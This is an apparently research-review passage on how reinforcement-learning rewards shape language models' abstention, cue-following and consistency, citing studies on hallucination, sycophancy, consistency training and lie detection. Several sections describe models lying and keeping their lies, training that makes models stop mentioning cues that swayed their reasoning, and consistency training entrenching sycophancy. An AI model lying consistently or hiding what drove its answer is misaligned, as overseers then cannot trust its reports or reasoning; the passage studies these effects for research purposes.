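A perfectly accurate checker can also discourage a model from saying it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They are mainly concerned with benchmarks, since nine of the ten popular ones they examined give no credit for abstaining, but RLVR uses the same scoring in training.

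A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is more than 0 only if

p > c / (1 + c).

The threshold is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.75 for c = 3 and 0.9 for c = 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in each test question and setting the penalty to t/(1 − t), which is the same formula solved for c. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

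Under right-or-wrong scoring, an "I don't know" in a GRPO group gets the same advantage as a wrong answer. In a group with four right answers, three wrong ones and one abstention, that advantage is −1. Groups with no right answer provide no training signal, so training directly discourages abstention only on questions that the model can sometimes answer. If the model also abstains less on unanswerable questions, that is a side effect of training on the answerable ones.

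### What a reward for agreement would add

DeepSeek-V3 would get nothing for its three different birthdays under a reward for agreement. It would get the full reward if it always gave the same date or always said that it doesn't know. The following calculation builds on the threshold above but isn't from any of these papers.

Suppose a model answers a question with probability x and abstains otherwise, and that whenever it answers, it gives the same answer. Two samples then agree with probability x² + (1 − x)². If agreement has a weight of λ, the average total reward is

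J(x) = x·m + λ·[x² + (1 − x)²], where m = p − (1 − p)c.

The agreement term is λ when the model always answers (x = 1) or always abstains (x = 0), but only λ/2 at x = 0.5. Because J curves upward, its maximum is always at one of the two ends. The difference between the ends, J(1) − J(0) = m, doesn't depend on λ. So the agreement reward removes the mixture of answering and abstaining, and the accuracy reward determines which of the two is the best policy. If errors aren't penalized, m is positive whenever p is, and the best policy is to answer every time, however unlikely the answer is to be right.

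Training may not reach the better end, because it improves the policy in small steps. The slope of J changes sign at

x = 1/2 − m/(4λ).

Training moves the model toward always answering if its initial answer rate is above this tipping point, and toward always abstaining if it is below. With p = 0.6, c = 1 and λ = 0.5, m is 0.2 and the tipping point is 0.4. A model that initially answers 30% of the time would therefore learn to always abstain, even though answering gives a higher average reward. With p = 0.4, the tipping point is 0.6, so a model that initially answers 70% of the time would learn to always answer, even though abstaining gives a higher average reward.

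Real models also give several different answers, which makes "I don't know" more likely to win a majority vote. Suppose a model says "I don't know" in 45% of samples and divides the rest among A, B and C in the proportions of the running example. A then appears in only 38.5% of samples, so the vote would reward "I don't know" even though the model gives an answer in 55% of samples.

An agreement reward therefore doesn't necessarily stop a model from saying that it is unsure. With a suitable penalty for errors, it could make the model abstain reliably on questions below the threshold. But it removes the warning users get when a model answers in some samples and abstains in others.

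### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some concern things nobody knows, and others omit a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. A language model scored the responses, and its scores matched human labels 88% of the time.

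In the benchmark's best-known result, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. This is not evidence about reinforcement learning, because developers made both models by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning generated by other models.

The better evidence comes from Tulu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Supervised tuning and DPO mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context, where supervised tuning sharply reduced it. The RLVR stage then lowered abstention, even though it included a KL penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues had no run without the penalty, so they could not tell whether it affected the size of the decline.

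The models still detected problems. Their reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer omitted, and a system prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to indicate when a problem is unsolvable.

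*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) compared four models before and after PPO training on competition mathematics. Every training prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Refusal rates on unanswerable questions were already low before training and fell further. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on unanswerable word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%. All runs used the same small KL penalty and entropy bonus, each with a coefficient of 0.001, so the study can't show whether either affected refusals.

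### Training on unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and give a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. They had a language model create these versions by deleting a necessary fact or making it vague. The table gives percentages for two of the four models.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary | With 10% unanswerable |
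|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 8 | 85 | 0 | 79 |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 9 | 99 | 1 | 70 |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 72 | 72 | 43 | 40 |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 | 57 | 50 | 15 | 12 |

Shi and colleagues interpret the factual results as a sign that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, so a model that refused every one would have scored 100%. The tests with answerable questions covered only mathematics.

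The reward can encourage excessive refusal. Suppose a share q of the training problems is unanswerable, the model can't tell which, and it solves a share p of the others. Its average reward is q if it always refuses and (1 − q)p if it always answers. With q = 10%, refusing earns a higher reward if p is below 11%, so the incentive affects only very hard problems. With q = 30%, the threshold rises to 43%, and with q = 50%, refusing earns more unless the model solves every answerable problem. In the experiments, making 50% of the training problems unanswerable lowered average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Also, about 13% of the problems Shi and colleagues checked by hand were not properly unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded the model for refusing a solvable problem.

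### How much should "I don't know" earn?

A developer can instead give every abstention a fixed reward u, where a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above u. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this tends to make models express uncertainty either too often or too rarely. On mathematics, a Llama model trained with u = 0.5 or 0.8 ended up expressing uncertainty in nearly all its training responses, while Qwen3-8B almost never did.

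Zeng and colleagues blame the way GRPO computes advantages. They show that an uncertain response has a negative advantage when

P_r > P_w · u/(1 − u),

where P_r and P_w are the shares of right and wrong responses in the group. This is the same as saying that more than a share u of the answers are right, which is exactly when answering pays more. So the Llama result is largely what the reward asks for, since that model solves only about 20% of the test problems. The Qwen result is harder to defend. With u = 0.8, its scores imply that it answered about 97% of the problems in one benchmark, Minerva, although only 48% of those answers were right.

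Their method, UCPO, compares right and wrong answers only with each other. Uncertain responses get the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = (1 − P_u) · P_w/(P_u + P_w) − P_u · P_r/(P_r + P_w),

where P_u is the share of uncertain responses. The first term encourages doubt when errors are common, and the second discourages it when most answers are right. With two right, four wrong and two uncertain responses, γ is 0.42, so training makes uncertainty more likely. With four right, one wrong and three uncertain, γ is −0.14 and uncertainty becomes less likely. If half of the answers are right, γ reaches zero when about 44% of responses are uncertain. The rule can therefore sustain a mixture of answers and abstentions on one question, which an agreement reward would work against.

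UCPO made models' answers more reliable when they did answer. On mathematics, 79.6% of the answers Qwen3-8B gave were right, compared with 75.6% for GRPO. For Llama, the figures were 28.5% and 20.1%. On multiple-choice questions, however, UCPO led to many refusals. Judging from its scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama abstained on about 69% of them and got 11% right, while the GRPO model got 27% right. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so most of the right answers lost were probably lucky guesses. On the easier MMLU-Redux questions, right answers fell from 71% to about 60%, which is a more serious loss. In their main sensitivity tests, Zeng and colleagues varied the formula's weighting and the group size, but not the KL penalty.

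### Leaving the decision to a threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the penalty proposed by Kalai and colleagues as a training reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They drew a random threshold t for each problem, stated it in the prompt and penalized errors by t/(1 − t). The model refused too often even at t = 0, where errors carry no penalty, and its refusals hardly depended on t. One possible reason is that the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. For a model that ignores t, the average penalty for an error is then infinite, so it does best to refuse unless it is certain. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which would have weakened this effect.

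Wu and colleagues' more successful version has the model state its confidence with every answer, and a program withholds the answer if the confidence is below the user's threshold. Averaging the reward over all thresholds gives the same formula as RLCR. The method changes the correctness reward and adds no stability term. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one 78% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 39% after ordinary PPO. With no answers withheld, its accuracy was 39.5%, slightly higher than PPO's 36.1%.

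The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the same measure rose from 14% before training to 54% after. But the trained model knew only 6% of the answers, so it would have scored 94% by declining to answer every question. Its score of 54% implies that it still gave a wrong answer to at least 40% of the questions.

People also don't usually express doubt with a number such as 0.6. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence, then use a second model to turn the scores into hedges. They keep the hedges out of reinforcement learning partly because reinforcement learning is prone to mode collapse and their measure wouldn't penalize repeating the same phrase.

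The main reward in RLMF is for confidence scores that match how consistently the model says the same thing across samples, not for consistency itself. The model also predicts how well its scores match, and responses with above-average scores count for more in training when that prediction is accurate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 before training, 0.51 after reinforcement learning without the prediction step and 0.83 with it. For a Llama model, the figures were 0.60, 0.77 and 0.84. After the responses were rewritten with hedges, the two models scored 0.83 and 0.82. Accuracy did not fall for either model.

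A model's stated confidence can match how often its samples agree and still be wrong. After the sharpening in the running example, a model that faithfully reported its confidence in answer A would state near certainty, although A is right only 70% of the time. A model could also earn the matching reward by making all its samples agree and always stating full confidence. Liu and colleagues counteract this with separate rewards for accuracy and for calibration against the true answers. Without those rewards, training for agreement could stop a model from expressing doubt while its stated confidence still matched its samples.

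## What is lost when a model is trained to answer the same under different prompts?

Training a model to give the same answer under different prompts reduces the influence of correct hints in the prompt about as much as that of wrong ones. This happens with and without reinforcement learning, because the model best meets the training objective by ignoring all hints. Supervised training to copy whole responses also makes a model less likely to mention a hint that changed its answer.

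### Why developers want the same answer

A customer who asks how to close a savings account should get the same instructions as one who asks how to shut it down. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses this example to explain why companies want answers that don't depend on wording. Hints in a prompt cause a similar problem. A model may switch to a wrong answer because the user favors it (sycophancy), or give bomb-making instructions because the request is framed as fiction (one kind of jailbreak).

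In many of these cases the model behaves well when asked directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* therefore uses the model's own response to the plain prompt as the target for the altered one. The developer doesn't have to supply correct answers, and the targets don't go out of date as an older model's responses would. But the training also copies bad behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that one such method increased sycophancy in models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic.

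Someone also has to decide which differences between prompts are irrelevant. Prabhune and colleagues want identical answers about loan eligibility and company policy, but they accept that medical advice should depend on whether the patient is pregnant.

### Rewarding agreement across paraphrases

Con-RAG, the method in the paper with the savings account example, uses GRPO to train a model that looks up documents before it answers. Each question has six paraphrases, and the model samples four responses to each paraphrase. The reward for a response is its average similarity to responses to the *other* paraphrases, measured by the words and short phrases they share.

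If similarity were 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, an answer's reward would be the fraction of responses to the other paraphrases that matched it. The reward would work like a majority vote across paraphrases, and would reduce variation among answers to the same paraphrase as well as between paraphrases. As with a majority vote, a model could earn the full reward by always giving the same wrong or generic answer.

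When an answer key is available, Con-RAG adds a reward for accuracy. The table shows results, in percentages, for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. A language model judged whether answers to different paraphrases of a question gave the same information.

| Reward | Exactly right | Same information across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 51.5 | 79.0 |
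| Accuracy only | 54.0 | 75.0 |
| Both | 60.0 | 81.8 |

Adding the agreement reward to the accuracy reward improved both agreement and accuracy here. One possible reason is that training on paraphrases gives the model more varied examples of each question.

For questions that need long answers, Con-RAG used only the agreement reward, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 to discourage empty agreement. On ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's consistency rose from 63% to 73%, and the share of answers judged correct rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 53% to 59%, but correctness fell from 61% to 59%. Overlap with the reference answers also fell, from 26.9 to 23.5, so the answers may have lost some content.

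The evidence for Prabhune and colleagues' entropy-based stability reward is weaker. Before training, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's replies to job questions had an average entropy of 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women. After training, both averages were 4.56. But the original gap was not statistically significant for either job questions (p = 0.07) or investment questions (p = 0.16), so there was little measured inconsistency to remove.

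### Four ways to make a model ignore a cue

Four methods train a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue, such as "I believe the answer is B". They differ in what they match between the two prompts, and only RMCT, described last, uses reinforcement learning.

**Matching the output.** Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced BCT. The original model answers the plain prompt, and supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of that exact response, including its reasoning, under the cued prompt. For a response y, the loss is

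−log π(y | cued prompt).

GPT-3.5-Turbo was trained with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) on prompts with a cue in which the user suggests an answer, then tested on prompts where the suggested answer was wrong. Before training, the cue made the model choose the suggested wrong option 23 percentage points more often. BCT reduced this effect to 3 points, while a control, fine-tuning on the model's own answers to prompts without cues, reduced it only to 16. For eight kinds of cue absent from the training data, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27 with BCT and to 38 with the control.

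**Matching activations.** ACT, introduced in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, works on the residual stream, the set of numbers that each layer of the network reads and updates. Its loss is the average squared distance

‖h(cued prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share, where h₀ comes from the original model. The researchers first tested the idea without training, by overwriting a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's activations on the cued prompt with those from the plain one. The model then resisted the cue 86% of the time, up from 49%. In training, ACT reduced sycophancy about as well as BCT but was less effective against jailbreaks.

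*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttCT. Each attention head distributes its attention over earlier tokens as probabilities. AttCT penalizes the difference between the attention distributions for the cued and plain prompts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

**Matching answer rates.** RMCT, from Imran and colleagues, samples 128 responses to each prompt and uses GRPO with the reward

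r = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p).

p and p_ref are the shares of responses that give the suggested answer with and without the cue, and T is 1 if the response being scored gives that answer and 0 otherwise. If p is 40% and p_ref is 5%, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14.

These rewards average to zero, since 0.40 × (−0.21) + 0.60 × 0.14 = 0. The average of (T − p)·∇log π over sampled responses is ∇p, so the expected update is

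−(p − p_ref)·∇p,

which is the gradient of −½(p − p_ref)² with p_ref held fixed. RMCT therefore reduces the squared gap between the two rates, and the push weakens as the gap closes.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation could undo this weakening. If the cued responses to each question formed their own group, the rewards in the example would become −1.22 and +0.82 whether the gap was 35 percentage points or one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, report that the released code instead standardizes over a batch of four questions, so questions with larger gaps still get larger updates.

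### Models stop mentioning the cue that swayed them

BCT trains a model to reproduce a response written without the cue. That response can't mention the cue, so BCT also trains the model not to mention it. This is a problem for developers who read a model's reasoning to find out what influenced its answer. When Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 cue-following responses by hand, those that followed a user's suggestion mentioned it 4% of the time before training and never after BCT. This is very weak evidence of the effect because both rates are so low.

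Imran and colleagues tested this directly with two models that reason before answering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. In the training cue, the user gave an argument for a wrong option and said it came from someone else. BCT used 2,048 such prompts plus ordinary instruction data, and RMCT used 64 questions with 128 samples for each version of the prompt. They then tested the models with this cue and five others on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

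The researchers counted how often adding a cue switched the answer to the suggested option, and how often the responses with switched answers contained text that would make no sense without the cue. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often when it switched their answer, both for the trained cue and on average for the other five. In a matched control trained on pairs of identical plain prompts, mentions stayed close to their original rate, so the consistency objective caused the loss, not fine-tuning in general.

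RMCT did not significantly reduce how often either model mentioned any of the five other cues, and GPT-OSS mentioned them more often on average. RMCT was less effective than BCT against the trained cue. Against the other five, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only RMCT produced a significant average improvement with GPT-OSS.

The exception is GPT-OSS, which mentioned the trained cue significantly less often after RMCT. Imran and colleagues warn that this can happen when responses that follow a cue are also more likely to mention it. Suppose that in the earlier example, 80% of the responses that follow the cue mention it, compared with 30% of the others. The average reward is then −0.084 for responses that mention the cue and +0.084 for those that don't, so training discourages mentions even though the reward formula doesn't refer to them.

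Chance could also explain part of the decline in mentions. Models often change their answers to hard questions from one sample to the next, so some apparent switches have nothing to do with the cue. Suppose the cue causes 40 switches and the model mentions it in half of them, while another 10 switches happen by chance and the model mentions the cue in none of them. The mention rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If training cuts the switches caused by the cue to 10 and the chance switches stay at 10, the rate falls to 5 out of 20, or 25%, even though the model still mentions the cue in half of the switches the cue causes.

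This can't easily explain the results for the other five cues. With GPT-OSS, BCT reduced mentions even though the average number of switches hardly changed. With Llama, BCT and RMCT reduced switches equally, but only BCT reduced mentions. Chance switches may have contributed more to the results for the trained cue.

### Right hints lose as much influence as wrong ones

The papers that introduced BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT tested them only with cues that named wrong answers, so a model that ignored every cue would have scored perfectly. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 questions, and tested them with cues that named right answers as well as cues that named wrong ones.

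They took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, before and after training, and added a cue naming either the right answer or another wrong one. The middle columns of the table show the percentage of questions on which the model gave the suggested answer when the cue came before the answer options.

| Model and method | Right cue, before → after | Wrong cue, before → after | Ratio of drops |
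|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 1.26 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 1.32 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 1.10 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 | 3.55 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 | 1.33 |
| Llama, AttCT | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 | 1.36 |
| Llama, RMCT | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 | 1.24 |

The last column comes from a broader test with cues at four positions in the prompt. It shows the loss of helpful influence (right cues correcting wrong answers) divided by the loss of harmful influence (wrong cues overturning right answers). Gupta and colleagues count a method as selective if this ratio is at most 0.5. Excluding BCT, the ratios ranged from 1.10 to 1.32 on Gemma and from 1.24 to 1.36 on Llama. BCT's ratio is higher because it barely reduced harmful influence on average across the four positions.

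Ratios above 1 arise partly because right cues started with more influence. As proportions of that original influence, the losses are about equal, with ratios between 0.84 and 1.06 except for Llama with BCT. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, but they had predicted that every method would make right cues less effective, and this happened in every run.

Whether ACT improves accuracy overall depends on how often users' hints are right. Without a hint, Llama answers about 55% of such questions correctly. When the hint came before the options, wrong hints overturned 39% of right answers before ACT and about 8% after, so ACT raised accuracy by 17 points when the hint was wrong. Right hints corrected 66% of wrong answers before ACT and 18% after, so ACT lowered accuracy by about 22 points when the hint was right. If hints are right more than about 45% of the time, and equally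 often on easy and hard questions, the model was therefore more accurate before training.

The models in these experiments are small and answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, although BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason first. A model that reasons could check a hint before accepting it. However, Gupta and colleagues cite Tang and Khanna (2026), who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models toward a target equivalent to BCT's and found that the models agreed less often with users who suggested the right answer.

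Gautam and colleagues found a similar lack of selectivity on a different task, in which prompts list harmless facts about a person's life until the model answers as if it were that person. They used BCT to train a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to resist such prompts for Adolf Hitler. When they tested the trained model on 44 characters, including benign cultural figures, it no longer adopted any of them.

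### The training depends on where the cue appears

Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question, then tested cues at other positions. The table shows the percentage of harmful influence each method removed. A negative number means the influence grew.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 40 | 18 |
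| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97 | 75 | 62 |

One likely reason is that a language model processes text from left to right. When the cue comes first, training can teach the model to process the question without being influenced by the cue. A cue at the end can't affect that processing, so what the model learned helps less. Cues after the options also had more influence to begin with, but the difference remained when the researchers compared cues of similar strength.

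RMCT held up best on Llama. Its results on Gemma are misleading because the trained model answered D to 54% of plain questions, so it seemed to resist any cue that named another letter. Under a stricter count that accounts for this preference, RMCT removed only 18% of the harmful influence when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

At higher learning rates, RMCT made Gemma give the same letter to nearly every question. The reward formula allows this because a model that always answers D gives the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue, so p equals p_ref and every reward is zero. The model matches the rates without learning anything about the questions, just as a majority-vote reward can lead a model to answer 0 to everything. Imran and colleagues describe an optional extra reward that holds the plain-prompt rates near their original values,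 but they did not use it in their experiments.

### The model can still be swayed by the same route

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether consistency training removes a small circuit of attention heads they had found in earlier work, which exists before any fine-tuning. In this circuit, "reader" heads pick up the letter a cue suggests, and "writer" heads pass much of its effect on to the answer. For questions where a cue still misled the trained model, they replaced the activations of these heads with their values from the plain prompt.

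This corrected 60% to 91% of the trained models' remaining errors, compared with 82% in the original Gemma model and 65% in the original Llama model. Doing this with random heads from the same layers corrected at most 12%. The trained models therefore still use the circuit when a cue misleads them.

For ACT and AttCT, most of the change lies in layers before the circuit. Copying the trained attention weights from one block of these layers into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying those from after the circuit reproduced at most 8%. This suggests that the two methods mostly weaken the signal that reaches the circuit. The test could not locate RMCT's changes, because RMCT also trains other kinds of weights.

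Gautam and colleagues concluded from a different analysis that ACT and AttCT share one pathway through the residual stream, while BCT changes the model in a different direction. Both findings can be true, because different changes can reduce the influence of the same circuit.

A circuit that remains in place might regain its influence during later training. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 125 steps on harmless instructions, and cues became more effective under every method. The same happened in the original models, and after subtracting that increase, they found no clear extra relapse on the trained cue.

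### Why the objective ignores whether a hint is right

A model can reach the lowest possible loss under all four methods by ignoring the cue. This is clearest in RMCT's reward. Suppose the suggested answer in the earlier example is correct, so the hint raises the model's accuracy from 5% to 40%. A right answer still earns −0.21 and a wrong one +0.14, because the formula compares only rates. BCT can also train a model to reject a correct cue. Of the 1,213 training cues in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, 239 named the right answer, but Gemma had to copy a different answer for 144 of these, and Llama for 114.

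It is sensible for a model to learn from this data to ignore such cues, since a hint that is right only 20% of the time provides little information about the answer to a question with four options. But users' suggestions are often more reliable. By Bayes' rule, a model should multiply its probability for each answer by the chance that the user would give this hint if that answer were right, then rescale. In the running example, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose a user suggests B, and that this user is right 80% of the time, with wrong suggestions split evenly between the other two answers. The products are 0.07, 0.16 and 0.01, so B's probability should rise to 67%.

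If the model's probabilities were 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the same hint would raise B to only 14%. A calibrated model can therefore keep answers it is sure of and take advice when it is unsure. If reinforcement learning sharpened a model's probabilities without teaching it anything, the model would wrongly reject the advice.

Gupta and colleagues tried to teach this selectivity with BCT by sampling training targets from the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. On Gemma, with hints treated as 80% reliable, the ratio of helpful to harmful losses was 1.45, compared with 1.26 for ordinary BCT. Another version used the answer key to keep correct targets, replace wrong ones when the cue was right, and drop the remaining questions. Its ratio was 1.06, which is still far from selective. Both versions mostly weakened the effect of training on right and wrong cues alike. Placing the training cues at all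 four positions made BCT work on cues at the end of the prompt, but the ratio was still 1.25 on Gemma and 1.42 on Llama.

A selective method probably has to reward correct answers instead of unchanged ones, and include enough correct hints that ignoring them lowers the reward. Gupta and colleagues cite Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the hint was right or wrong. Their models kept their performance when the hint was right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting good arguments, whereas preference training on both resisting and accepting persuasion could teach it when to accept an argument. In a benchmark by Yang and Yeung (2026), preference training also taught models to judge when a hint was reliable, while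 supervised training on the same targets did not.

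## Does training for stability remove deception?

Training for stability can remove some lies that vary between samples, but it also removes honest doubt and does nothing about consistent lies. It can even make lying more consistent, because the penalty on variation is lowest when the model always gives the same answer, whether or not it is true. In experiments on deliberately misaligned models, consistency training reduced some kinds of misbehavior in most runs but sycophancy in only a quarter.

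### Four kinds of answer

People often catch liars by finding contradictions in their stories. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Catch an AI Liar* that testers can look for inconsistencies in language models too, for example by resetting a conversation and replaying it in different ways. If a false story is harder to keep consistent than a true one, penalizing unstable output might mostly penalize lies.

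Suppose a customer asks a company's model whether a battery can overheat. The effect of a stability penalty on the model's answers depends on whether they vary, not on whether they are honest.

| Kind of answer | What the model has read | Replies across samples | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and sure | A report that the battery overheats | Always yes | None |
| Honest and unsure | Nothing conclusive | Sometimes yes, sometimes no | Pressure to settle on one reply |
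| Deceptive and unsteady | The report | Sometimes yes, sometimes no | Pressure to settle on one reply |
| Deceptive and steady | The report | Always no | None |

The penalty doesn't determine which reply the model settles on. A model that sometimes lies about a fault may end up always admitting it or always denying it, just as a model that is unsure of an answer may end up always answering or always abstaining.

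There are also reasons to expect a model to lie consistently. A flat denial requires no invented details, so it is as easy to repeat as the truth. And if a deceptive reply earns more reward than an honest one, reinforcement learning will concentrate probability on it, which could make the lie consistent even without a stability term.

### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 deceptive and 950 honest. Of the deceptive answers, 60%, or 30, are unstable, meaning that they change when a tester samples again. Of the honest ones, 20%, or 190, are unstable because the model is unsure. A penalty on instability then acts on 220 answers, of which 190, or 86%, are honest. It doesn't act on the 20 deceptive answers that are stable.

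Instability is still some evidence of deception here, since 14% of the unstable answers are deceptive, compared with 5% of all answers. But honest answers are so much more common that they make up most of the unstable ones. In general, if a share b of answers is deceptive, and shares d of the deceptive answers and h of the honest ones are unstable, the deceptive share of unstable answers is

b·d / [b·d + (1 − b)·h].

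When a model gives 19 honest answers for every deceptive one, half of its unstable answers are deceptive only if deceptive answers are 19 times as likely as honest ones to be unstable.

Better separation between honest and deceptive answers would help, mainly if it came from fewer unstable honest answers. If all 50 deceptive answers were unstable and nothing else changed, 79% of the unstable answers would still be honest. If the share of honest answers that were unstable instead fell from 20% to 2%, only 19 of the 49 unstable answers, or 39%, would be honest. A developer could try this by applying the penalty only to questions that the model answers steadily when it has no incentive to lie, though the penalty would still miss the 20 stable deceptive answers.

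Stability training can also make the remaining deceptive answers harder to find. Suppose a model gives 50 deceptive answers, 30 of which change when the model is sampled again. Training then makes every answer stable, so that 15 of those 30 become honest and the other 15 become consistently deceptive. The number of deceptive answers falls from 50 to 35, but sampling again, which would have flagged 30 of them before training, now flags none.

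### Is instability a sign of deception?

*Semantic entropy*, a well-known measure of unstable answers, detects a kind of error, not lies. To compute it, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024) sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing, judged by whether each implies the other. In the simplest version, semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, so ten answers that split 7, 2 and 1 among three meanings give 0.80 nats, as in the running example. Ten different wordings of one meaning give zero.

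Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time. Entropy that ignores meaning did so 69% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They distinguish these from errors learned from bad training data and from cases where a model "lies" to gain a reward, and they warn that the method doesn't help when outputs are systematically wrong. (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that recur however a tester phrases the question.)

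*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) later tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers were only slightly more varied than right ones, and semantic entropy ranked them correctly just 58% of the time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies *self-consistent errors*, wrong answers whose meaning stays the same in all 15 additional samples. Semantic entropy ranked these errors correctly only 36% to 54% of the time, compared with 82% to 92% for errors that varied. Much of this gap follows from the definition, since answers that never vary in meaning have almost no semantic entropy. The more informative result is that, on science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

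A model may represent a misconception as true, so a self-consistent error is not necessarily a lie. But a steady answer can easily be false, and training for agreement could turn varying errors into self-consistent ones. Comparing models can help find self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases.

Experiments on actual lies suggest that models often maintain them. Pacchiardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. They told GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked follow-up questions, and it maintained its lies in more than 80% of cases. This rose to more than 90% when the prompt had it think through the lie privately first.

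Their lie detector therefore can't depend on the model contradicting its story. Instead, the model answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions that aren't tailored to the lie, some of them nonsensical. A simple classifier then predicts from the pattern of answers whether the model has just lied. The detector also worked on other models and on models fine-tuned to lie, but the researchers did not test it on lies that arose from reinforcement learning.

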